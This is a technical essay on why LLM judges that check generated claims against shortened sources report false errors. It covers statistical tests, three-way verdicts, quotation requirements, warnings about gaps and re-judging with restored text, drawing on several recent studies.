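Suppose the judge flags 14 claims only with the abridged source and 3 only with the full one. If the cut made no difference, each of these 17 claims would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. *McNemar's exact test*, which Kumar and colleagues used for their own comparisons, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible sequences of 17 tosses, and the number with three heads or fewer is

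1 + 17 + 136 + 680 = 834.

Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 1,668 / 131,072, or about 0.013. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 80 tries, so the cut probably caused false reports.

If noise produced the 3 flags that appeared only with the full source, it probably also produced about 3 of the 14, so 11 is a better estimate of the number of gap errors. The test also doesn't measure how serious the problem is, because 11 extra false reports would matter much more among 200 claims than among 20,000.

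Repeated runs make the comparison more reliable. The judge could assess each claim five times with each source, and the team could take the majority verdict. Those five runs still count as one observation because they concern the same claim. As a check, the team could also compare two sets of runs on the same abridged source, since any disagreement between them must be noise.

Claims from the same document aren't independent either. If the 14 claims all concern what happened at the clinic after 10 March, one missing sentence may have caused all of them, and the coin-toss calculation greatly overstates the evidence. Kumar and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole answers instead of single passages to estimate their uncertainty. A team checking records could resample whole documents.

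Another easy mistake is to repeat the judgement only for the claims that the judge flagged the first time. This saves money, but some of those flags were noise that would have disappeared on a second run anyway, and they would be mistaken for gap errors. No claim could appear in the group flagged only with the full source, so the comparison would always favour restoring the text. The team needs to judge every claim, or a random sample of them, with both the shortened and the full source.

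### Why false alarms dominate when errors are rare

Even a judge with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false reports if nearly all of the claims are correct. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 18 of the wrong claims (90%) and 49 of the 980 correct ones (5%). Only 18 of the 67 claims it flags are wrong, so its precision is 27%.

Now suppose that shortening the source raises the false alarm rate to 15% and leaves detection unchanged. The judge makes 147 false reports, and precision falls to 18 in 165, or 11%. These figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. In general, if a share π of the claims is wrong, the judge detects a share d of those, and its false alarm rate is f, then

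precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half of the reports in this example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below 2%.

Precision measured on a test set can be misleading if errors are more common there than in real use. About 80% of the summaries in FINAL contain at least one error, and few real systems perform that badly. Ahuja and colleagues' plot-hole detector had a precision of 81% when half of the stories had a planted error. With the same detection and false alarm rates, its precision would fall to about 8% if only one story in 50 had an error.

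MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, encountered this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's LLM judges, which each check its products for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second model examined those reported failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

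A second model can be wrong too, so the researchers also audited reports on 2,482 artificial test cases. Only 24 of the 4,002 reports were real, a precision of 0.6%. They then chose a suitable model for each judge, rewrote the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, and had many of the judges assess each case several times and report a failure only if every run agreed. The number of reports fell to 88, of which 43 were real, raising precision to 48.9%.

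The judges also caught all 570 of a separate set of severe failures, which the team had written to be obvious. It is unknown how many milder failures the judges now miss. The improvement in precision is probably somewhat overstated, because the team tuned and measured the judges on the same cases. It also audited the two sets of reports differently, using fixed rules for part of the first set and checking all of the second by hand.

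Requiring several runs to agree works well against random mistakes. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of falsely flagging a claim on each run, it would do so three times in a row for only one in 8,000 claims. But gap errors aren't random, because the same text is missing on every run. Without the sentence about the clinic's reopening, the judge may well reject claim B every time.

Some of MagicSchool's false reports may have been gap errors. The company gave many of its judges only a single response, without the user's message or the earlier conversation, to avoid overloading them. Rohlfs and colleagues don't sort the false reports by cause. A restoration test on a few hundred of them would show how many were caused by the missing conversation.

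### Reasoning and strict limits on false alarms

Having a judge reason before it answers often helped reduce false reports in Min and colleagues' experiments. But Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that it can hurt performance when very few false alarms are acceptable. They tested models on two tasks, recognising unsafe text and recognising answers that their sources don't support.

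The evaluation used the probabilities the model gave to yes and no, rather than just its final answer. A developer can then choose a threshold, such as one that flags no more than 1% of good answers, and see how many bad ones the model still catches. Reasoning usually improved overall accuracy, but at the 1% limit, a model trained to recognise unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and only 13.8% with reasoning.

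The explanation seems to be overconfidence. As a model reasoned, its probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Once false alarms score as high as real errors, no threshold can separate them.

A strict limit on false alarms can make judges that check sources miss many more errors. On RAGTruth, the collection that includes the question about adding a second storey, a small specialised judge using reasoning caught 75.6% of the bad answers at its normal setting, with a false alarm rate of 12.2%. When its false alarm rate was limited to 1%, it caught 6.9%. In a batch like the one above, with 20 wrong claims in 1,000, the judge at that limit would find one or two of them and raise about ten false alarms.

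Reasoning did help on questions about Covid-19, where the model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the bad answers at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the probabilities from the two methods caught 79.2%, and on the other sets of questions the average generally matched or beat the better method. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked much less well. On several of the safety tests, the numbers were too coarse to catch any unsafe text within the 1% limit. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison on a current judge before turning its reasoning off.

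## Letting the judge say that the source does not settle the matter

If a judge can answer only "supported" or "not supported", it can report a true claim as an error without misreading anything. The shortened clinic source contains only the closure on 3 March, so "not supported" is the correct label for claim B, about Dr Osei's 40 patients. Anyone who treats that label as an error report may delete a true sentence.

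### What a two-way verdict merges

If the only verdicts are "supported" and "not supported", all four clinic claims are "not supported" on the abridged source. Adding a third verdict, "not addressed", for the other three leaves only claim A, which has the wrong date, as "not supported". Someone can then correct A's date straight away, but has to find more text before deciding about the others.

The third verdict matters more as the source gets shorter, because deleting sentences from a consistent source removes support without creating contradictions. Suppose a letter makes 100 claims, of which the full record supports 96, contradicts one and doesn't address three. If shortening the record removes the support for half of the 96, a perfect two-way judge would flag 4 claims before the cut and 52 after it. A perfect three-way judge would report at most one contradiction in either case.

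A judge that can answer "not addressed" might report no errors at all, because shortening the source can also remove the sentence that exposes the real error, as it does for the wrong number of patients in claim C. So "not addressed" shouldn't count as a pass. If the claim matters, someone still has to check it against more of the source.

### How the third label came and went

A third label, for claims that the source does not settle, is older than LLM judges. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. Their agreement on the labels was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

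*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) says the NotEnoughInfo label means that Wikipedia doesn't contain enough information. But according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the annotators checked claims only against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. A claim could therefore get this label even if a later section of the same page settled it. Having this third label kept true claims from being marked as errors when FEVER's shortened source left out the evidence.

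Later methods for scoring long texts dropped the distinction. *FActScore* (2023) divides a text y into a set of small facts, A_y, and calculates the share that a chosen source C supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in A_y that C supports) / |A_y|.

A fact adds nothing to the score f(y) if the source contradicts it or never mentions it. The score is a reasonable measure of how much of a text someone can confirm from the source, but 1 − f(y) isn't an error rate, because it also counts unmentioned facts, which may be true.

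Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that such methods assume every claim can be shown to be true or false. Their method extracts only checkable claims and has a third label for those the evidence doesn't settle. A faster successor, *VeriFastScore* (2025), went back to two labels.

Even when a judge uses three labels, the final score can merge two of them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the VeriScore method with GPT-5 as the judge, and defines factuality as the share of claims that are supported. A reader who sees only that score can't tell whether the other claims conflicted with the evidence or the search found nothing about them.

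### LLMpedia's rule about silence

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) reported the three labels separately. They had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples of them. A small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with evidence from Wikipedia or a list of 133 approved websites. The evidence search used only the name of the article's subject, so the article's wording could not affect which evidence it found.

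The judge could label a claim supported, refuted or insufficient. To call a claim refuted, it needed a positive statement in the evidence that was logically incompatible with the claim. The prompt states as a critical rule that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence", and it gives three examples:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A school was founded in 1920. | It was founded in 1850. | Refuted |
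| A school was founded in 1920. | It is in Paris and offers art programmes. | Insufficient |
| The Bauhaus influenced the curriculum. | There is no mention of the Bauhaus or of influences on the curriculum. | Insufficient |

The evidence in the Bauhaus example reads more like a judge's note than a source, but it shows the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. Another part of the prompt works against the rule. The judge has to choose a type of error for each refuted claim, and one option is that the claim mentions something that doesn't exist. Sources seldom state that a thing doesn't exist, so a judge would usually have to choose that option just because the source doesn't mention the thing.

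In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. A judge with only two labels would have marked nearly a third of the claims "not supported", although the evidence contradicted only about one in 26 of those.

The model had started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then written articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on. The share of unverifiable claims rose from 14.4% two links away from Bush to 43.0% six links away, while the refuted share was about 1% at both distances.

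Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation can't verify what the model knows about them. The figures don't establish this. If a model invents a detail about a little-known engineer's childhood, Wikipedia probably has no sentence that contradicts it, so under the rule the judge labels the invention "insufficient". The 1.2% includes only claims that the judge found in conflict with the evidence, so the share of false claims could be much higher.

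LLMpedia also states that without the rule, a judge would treat silence as refutation and report too many false claims. This is plausible, but the paper reports no comparison with a judge that lacked the rule. The closest evidence comes from CROWN-QA, where stating a rule about silence reduced wrong "no" answers for all three models. However, that rule let silence count as evidence for "no" when the source was complete, which LLMpedia's rule does not.

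After the judge answers, a program searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and "not specified". If it finds one in the explanation for a "refuted" verdict, it changes the verdict to "insufficient" and logs the change. This affected 2.3% of the claims the judge had first labelled "refuted".

The program takes little compute, but it can discard reports of real errors and keep false reports. A judge might correctly explain that the source gives 1850 as the founding date and does not mention 1920, and the program would discard that report because of the phrase "does not mention". It would keep the false report about claim B if the judge explained that the clinic had closed, because that explanation contains no such phrase.

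A human annotator checked 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia (33 of each kind) and 30 of those based on other websites (ten of each). The annotator agreed with the judge least often on "refuted" verdicts, at 81.8% for Wikipedia and 70.0% for other websites. Agreement on the other two kinds was between 87.9% and 93.9%. Saeed and Razniewski explain that in the hard cases, people and the judge could disagree about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just failed to mention it.

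In the Wikipedia sample, the annotator counted 24 refuted claims where the judge had 33. This conflicts with the 81.8% agreement rate, which would mean the annotator accepted 27 of the 33 verdicts. The annotator rejected at least 27% of the "refuted" verdicts if the count is right, or 18% if the agreement rate is right. Both are far more than the 2.3% that the program changed.

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out in the totals. But the sample had equal numbers of each verdict, while in the articles "insufficient" was about 25 times as common as "refuted". The annotator overturned two of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts. If one of those two claims was refuted, the same rate across all the articles would add about 0.9 percentage points to the reported 1.2% of claims refuted.

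### Making the judge quote the conflict

Requiring the judge to show each contradiction is an alternative to searching its explanations for telltale phrases. The judge has to quote the claim and the source passage, then explain why both can't be true. If it reported a contradiction only because the source has no information about the claim, it will have no passage to quote.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses quotations to find contradictions in long stories written by language models. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, collects passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records the quotations, their locations and an explanation. The earlier part of a story serves as the source for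 the later part.

Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories in which a model had planted 1,000 errors. Of the checker's 622 reports, 550 were correct, so its precision was 88% and it found 55% of the planted errors. Two professional novelists found less than a fifth. The stories had five planted errors each on average, which makes high precision easier to reach than in a mostly correct text. Li and colleagues didn't test a version without quotations, so the quotations' effect is unknown, although requiring citations reduced false reports in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

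A simple program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source, which rules out invented passages. But two genuine quotations may still be compatible. Li and colleagues print five examples of the checker's successes, and at least three of them are doubtful:

- **The opera house.** The narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, and later describes a night when it was "alive with anticipation". The checker reported a contradiction, but the later passage could be a memory from before the building fell into ruin.
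- **The hitchhiker.** The narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and elsewhere answers "About six years". The checker took the first passage to mean ten years on the road. It actually gives a starting date of about 1990, so the answer fits if the conversation took place around 1996.
- **The box of books.** A label dates a donation to 1983, and a character recalls that her grandmother donated the books when she was in middle school. These conflict only if she was at middle school in some other year. The checker's explanation puts her there in the late 1970s, but neither quotation contains that date.

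In both the opera house and clinic examples, the judge assumes that a place stayed in the same state. An explanation can reveal this assumption even though a quotation can't. To explain the conflict with claim B, a judge would have to write that the clinic was still closed on 12 March, and a reader could see that this isn't in the quoted passage.

Quotations also can't show that the judge has seen everything relevant. Both passages about the opera house might come from a summary that left out the words "twenty years earlier".

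The checker's format requires a second quotation only "if applicable", because some of its error types concern something missing from the story. These include an effect without a cause, such as a character using a skill they never learned, and a plot element that the story introduces and then abandons. Reports of these errors may be false when the source is shortened, because the cut may have removed the scene in which the character learned the skill. For an abridged source, a developer should make both quotations compulsory and drop these error types.

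Li and colleagues acknowledge that their two labels, consistent and contradictory, don't separate mistakes from information that an author deliberately delays, as in a surprise ending. A reader who has only the first half of a mystery can't reliably tell the two apart either.

### Judges that take a side anyway

A third verdict helps only if judges use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges four options: supports, refutes, not enough information, and conflicting. The last is for evidence that points both ways, which the three relations don't cover because they assume a consistent source. The test used AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence selected by annotators. The table shows how often four recent judges answered "supports" or "refutes" when AVeriTeC's label was one of the other two.

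| Judge | Took a side when the evidence was insufficient (35 claims) | Took a side when the evidence conflicted (150 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% |

The figures for insufficient evidence are imprecise because a single claim changes them by almost three percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra's true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. These figures also include wrong "supports" verdicts, so only some of the mistakes are false error reports. On a second, artificially constructed set with 50 cases of insufficient evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra judged the claim either supported or contradicted in 38% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 42%.

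Xu looked more closely at the claims with conflicting evidence, including one that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. An older panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The judges often detected such conflicts when asked about them directly. In a new session, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting cases where it had chosen support or refutation, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly, they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance,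 so their answers to this question are hard to interpret.

These results show that a judge may be able to quote the passage that should change its verdict and still give the wrong verdict, so requiring quotations will not prevent every error. Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side before deciding. This reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of taking a side on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, but its false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence rose from 9% to 20%, so much of the improvement came from the model using the "conflicting" label more readily.

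The prompt's definition of the label had a larger effect. Xu's main prompt described "conflicting" at length, gave three examples and told the judge not to reduce mixed evidence to "refutes". When the prompt only briefly defined each label, all four judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Xu didn't run this comparison to test "not enough information", but it suggests that adding a label to a list without explaining it may have little effect.

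The correct answers are uncertain. When two people independently relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10, and they never both labelled the same claim conflicting. Xu therefore presents the rates as disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, not as confirmed mistakes.

Systems that search for their own evidence have done even worse on these labels. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence. This may be partly because both labels are rare. Only 35 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set have insufficient evidence, so a system that never used that label would lose at most seven percentage points of accuracy. Developers who tune a judge for overall accuracy therefore have little reason to improve how it handles these labels.

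Judges of summaries can also use the third label too rarely. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short advertising texts generated from hotel descriptions. They classified errors as "non-checkable" (absent from the description), "misleading" (taken out of context) or "incorrect" (contradicting the description). Human annotators found non-checkable content in 20% of the texts and incorrect content in 7%. Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution but used "non-checkable" too rarely, while GPT-4o reported far too many errors, especially "incorrect" ones, often for nonsensical reasons. Asking the models to be more lenient and showing them a correct text made them report more errors.

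The human labels in that study are a poor standard, since only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample and found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as an error. If so, people also treated a failure to find a detail as evidence against it, even though they had the whole text and a search function.

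### Tests that are too easy to pass

A judge's good score on "not enough information" can be misleading because it depends on how the test examples were made. FEVER, for instance, records no evidence sentences for claims with that label, so anyone testing a judge on them has to decide what to give it as evidence. The simplest choices are a blank, a standard notice that there is no evidence, or a passage about something else.

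Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied what a model can learn from such examples in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, and changed only the text supplied for the insufficient cases. The easy versions used a fixed notice or an unrelated passage. The hard versions used text that shared many words with the claim, or sentences that didn't settle the claim but came from a paper cited for it.

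Three small models trained with the fixed notice all scored 1.000 when the test used the same notice, but they scored 0.000 on the hard versions in all 15 training runs. They had learned to recognise the notice and never used the label when the text was on topic. Training on unrelated passages helped only a little. One of the models then recognised 22% of the 54 hard examples that people had confirmed to be insufficient. Training on a balanced mixture of easy and hard examples raised this to 92%.

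The abridged clinic source is a hard case of this kind. "The clinic closed on 3 March" is about the same clinic and month as claim B, so a judge that checks for blank or irrelevant text has no reason to choose "not addressed".

Most of the mistakes in this study were false "support" verdicts, the opposite of falsely reported errors. Harder training examples reduced those, but didn't clearly reduce false refutations. On the 54 confirmed examples, the model wrongly answered "refute" 21% of the time after training on unrelated passages, 17% after training on text with many shared words and 25% after training on sentences from cited papers. A single score for the third label would hide the difference between the two kinds of mistake, so Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting false support and false refutation separately.

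Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM with no special training, did much better. It recognised 96% of the confirmed examples, partly because it overused the label, choosing it for 45% of a test set in which only 34% of the cases were insufficient. After training with the fixed notice, it recognised 1%. Fine-tuning a judge on easy examples can therefore destroy an ability it already had.

A more realistic way to make test examples is to start with evidence that settles a claim and delete part of it. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method that keeps the remaining text fluent, so that an awkward gap doesn't reveal the deletion. Its dataset, SufficientFacts, contains human judgements of whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. Training models on pairs of complete and reduced evidence made them better at recognising insufficient evidence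 and at judging claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes in its summary of this work that how well the models noticed an omission depended on what was removed.

A team could apply this method to its own records. For claim B, it would first give the judge the full clinic source, where the correct verdict is "supported". It would then remove the sentence about the 40 patients, which changes the correct verdict to "not addressed". A harder version would also remove the mention of the reopening, and the correct verdict would still be "not addressed". The judge should get credit only if all three verdicts are right, since a judge that always answered "not addressed" would otherwise score two out of three.

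People need to check the results, because the remaining text may still settle the claim. Annotators examined 250 of Qiu and colleagues' candidate examples and rejected 10.8% because the claim was actually supported or refuted, or because the example was ambiguous or invalid.

### A verdict form

A practical form can ask the judge to complete five fields for each claim:

1. **Claim:** the exact words from the generated text.
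2. **Passage:** the exact words from the source that bear on the claim, or "none".
3. **Reason:** why the passage supports the claim, or why both can't be true.
4. **Assumption:** anything the reason depends on that the source doesn't state and an ordinary missing sentence could overturn, or "none".
5. **Verdict:** supported, contradicted or not addressed.

The verdict comes last so that the judge writes down its evidence first. The judge may choose "contradicted" only if it has quoted a passage, explained the conflict and entered "none" under assumption. If the conflict depends on an assumption, the verdict is "not addressed", but the assumption stays on the form. When the source doesn't mention something, the judge may choose "contradicted" for that reason only if the quoted passage shows that the source is complete on that point, as with the full log of Dr Osei's patients.

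With the abridged source, a judge should complete the form like this:

| Claim | Passage | Reason | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The clinic closed on 5 March." | "The clinic closed on 3 March for repairs." | One closure can't begin on two dates. | None | Contradicted |
| B. "Dr Osei saw 40 patients there on 12 March." | "The clinic closed on 3 March for repairs." | Doctors don't see patients in a closed clinic. | The clinic was still closed on 12 March. | Not addressed |
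| C. "Dr Osei saw 60 patients there on 12 March." | "The clinic closed on 3 March for repairs." | Doctors don't see patients in a closed clinic. | The clinic was still closed on 12 March. | Not addressed |
| D. "The clinic has a garden." | None | None | None | Not addressed |

A program can check that each quoted passage is in the source and that every "contradicted" verdict has a passage and no assumption. If the program changes a verdict, it should also keep the original, so that the judge's decisions can be told apart from the program's. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* likewise distinguishes a judge that declines to decide from a rule that overrides it, because the two need different fixes. Frequent overrides would suggest that the judge doesn't understand the form.

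The assumption field also shows what to check next. For B and C, that is whether the clinic had reopened by 12 March and how many patients Dr Osei saw there. D has no particular passage to resolve, and the decision depends on whether the text may include details that its source lacks.

The entries for B and C are identical apart from the claim. This is correct because nothing in the abridged source distinguishes 40 patients from 60.

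## Warning the judge about gaps, and restoring the missing text

Supplying more of the record would establish how many patients Dr Osei saw. Warning the judge that the record has gaps takes less effort, and Shah and colleagues measured how such a warning affects the judge's verdicts.

In the experiment, the incomplete record hid real errors but didn't create false ones. The result still matters for false errors, because a warning changes how much the judge relies on its source, which affects both the real errors it misses and the false ones it reports.

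### An amendment record with half its entries deleted

Shah and colleagues used internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. The publisher's index shows which RFCs have replaced which. The researchers chose 48 replacements and, for each one, wrote questions about which document specified something on a given date. They paired the questions with four kinds of answer:

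- A *fault* cites the old RFC after its replacement came out, so it is wrong.
- A *control* correctly cites the new RFC.
- A *date control* cites the old RFC for a date before the replacement existed, so it is correct.
- A *decoy* cites an RFC that a newer one has updated but not replaced, so it is also correct.

Date controls help detect judges that flag every old document, and decoys help detect judges that flag a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the best judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls.

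Each judge received the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. The researchers deleted any sentence that said one RFC had replaced the other, so the judges had to infer it. When the researchers added a line from the correct amendment record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, which a simple lookup program could also do. The record also reduced false alarms. For example, GPT-5.5 flagged eight decoys without it and none with it.

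The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the record wrongly listed the old RFC as in force for 24 of the faults. Each cell in the table shows how many of those 24 faults the judge caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged.

| What the judge had besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
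| No record | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record with "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record with "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| "In force" as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| "In force" with a warning about gaps | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

When given the "in force" line along with both texts, every judge missed faults that it had caught from the texts alone. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection. Every judge also caught fewer faults with a second random choice of deletions. The two choices shared 12 replacements, so the result covers only 36 different ones.

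Listing a replaced RFC as "in force" is a false statement, so it breaks the premise that a shortened source adds nothing new. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but with it the judges caught few of the errors they had begun to miss when the source was shortened, possibly because they assumed the record was complete. Making that assumption about a list of Dr Osei's patients leads a judge to reject true claims, but here it would lead the judge to accept false ones, because the missing entry was the evidence against the answer.

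### What the warning changed

The warning told the judge that the record omitted some replacements, so a document listed as in force might have a successor. With this warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of their lost catches, while Gemma recovered few. The gains are statistically clear for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude had lost only eight catches, and its gain was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

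With the warning, false alarms on decoys also returned to the levels seen with no record, six for Gemini and eight for GPT-5.5. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts should have flagged fewer decoys than it did with no record. Shah and colleagues think the judges more likely switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations well. With half of the replacements deleted, a replaced RFC had a 50% chance of appearing as "in force", while a current one always appeared that way. By Bayes' rule, seeing "in force" only halves the odds that an RFC has been replaced. A judge that was 90% sure of a replacement from the texts should still be about 82% sure after seeing it, and should still flag the answer. So a judge that weighed the record perfectly would behave much like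 one that ignored it, except in borderline cases.

A better test would use a record that misses only 1% of replacements. An entry of "in force" would then divide the odds of a replacement by 100, so a judge that still flagged as many decoys would clearly be ignoring good evidence.

Some of the false alarms are also debatable. All four judges flagged an answer for citing RFC 6810, although RFC 8210 had only updated that document and did not replace it. But the update introduced a new version of the protocol, so a reader might reasonably prefer a citation to RFC 8210.

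The judges may also have noticed the conflict between the record and the texts but had no way to report it. After seeing the main results, the researchers added a "record conflict" code to the list of reasons a judge could give. With the "in force" record, Gemini used the code on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. Gemini could therefore detect many of the conflicts it had not reported before, though it still never reported that the document had been replaced. Claude caught 13 faults in this run instead of nine, without using the code.

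The judges used the code on only two correct answers, both decoys, so it seems worth offering even though only one of the four judges used it often.

A similar warning for a judge with a summary might read: "This summary omits some events, so a place it describes as closed may have reopened." That should make the judge less likely to reject claim B, but if the judge then treats the whole summary as unreliable, it may also miss the wrong date in claim A. Shah and colleagues did not test how warnings affect false contradictions, so a team would need to count both false contradictions and missed errors before relying on a warning.

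### Judging twice

A warning can't supply the number of patients. The restoration test, which diagnoses why a judge reported an error, can also become a routine step that removes false reports:

1. Judge every claim against the abridged source.
2. For each reported contradiction, search the full source for text about the claim and about any assumption behind the report.
3. Judge the claim again with the retrieved text.
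4. Report the contradiction only if the judge still finds one.

A search for "40 patients" finds the sentence that supports claim B. The full source doesn't mention 11 March, so the search for a claim about that day also has to test the assumption that the clinic was still closed, or it may miss the reopening date.

The number of tokens the judge reads depends mainly on how often it rereads the same text. Suppose a hospital has 20 letters with 50 claims each, and each letter has a patient record of 100,000 tokens. The judge checks each claim separately against a 5,000-token summary and flags 150 of the 1,000 claims. It then judges each flagged claim again using 4,000 tokens of retrieved text.

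| Procedure | Input tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, then a second judgement of 150 claims | 5,000,000 + 600,000 = 5,600,000 | $28 |
| Full record for every claim | 100,000,000 | $500 |

These figures leave out the cost of the search and the judge's output. They also assume that the provider charges full price each time the judge rereads a text, but many providers store recent input and charge less for reusing it. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports a price for stored input of about a thirtieth of the normal price. At that discount, the full records would cost about $26 and the two-step procedure about $4, if every repeated token qualified. The procedure would still save about $22, but few teams would risk false errors in hospital letters for that amount.

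The second judgement can remove false reports, but it can't find an error that the first one missed. Suppose the full records contradict 20 of the 1,000 claims, and only eight of these errors can be detected from the summaries. The judge's 150 reports then include eight real errors and 142 false ones. If the second judgement removes 135 of the false reports and keeps all the real ones, precision rises from 5% to 53%, but the procedure still finds only 40% of the real errors.

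Claim C shows how the procedure misses the other 12, and why it can miss more real errors when the first judge is more careful. A careless judge rejects both B and C because the clinic had closed, so both get a second judgement, which clears B and finds the wrong number in C. A careful judge marks both as not addressed, so neither is judged again and the wrong number in C goes unnoticed.

A team could also retrieve text for the claims marked "not addressed". 500 such claims would add 2 million tokens, or $10 at the full price. If the summary consists of copied sentences that have kept their meaning, then by the subset argument a claim it supports needs no second judgement. Skipping the second judgement isn't safe for a rewritten summary, or for an amendment record that wrongly lists a document as in force.

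### When the retrieved text is not enough

The second judgement can be as unreliable as the first if the search finds the wrong passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check for this. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information for someone to give a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

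The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it before the second judgement. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Its instructions were to list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any about hidden assumptions. For claim B, one of these should be whether the clinic was open on 12 March.

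Joren and colleagues also asked several models to answer the questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers, refusals and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient context: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient context: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
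| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

These models all date from 2024, so current ones may more reliably decline to answer. The results still suggest that when the retrieved text isn't sufficient, the system should leave the claim unresolved and skip the second judgement, because a model may answer confidently anyway.

A correct second verdict doesn't show that the search worked, either. On larger sets of questions, the strongest models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. They had sometimes learned the answer in training, and they could guess when a question had only two possible answers. A judge deciding whether to keep a reported error also has few options, so it will sometimes be right by luck.

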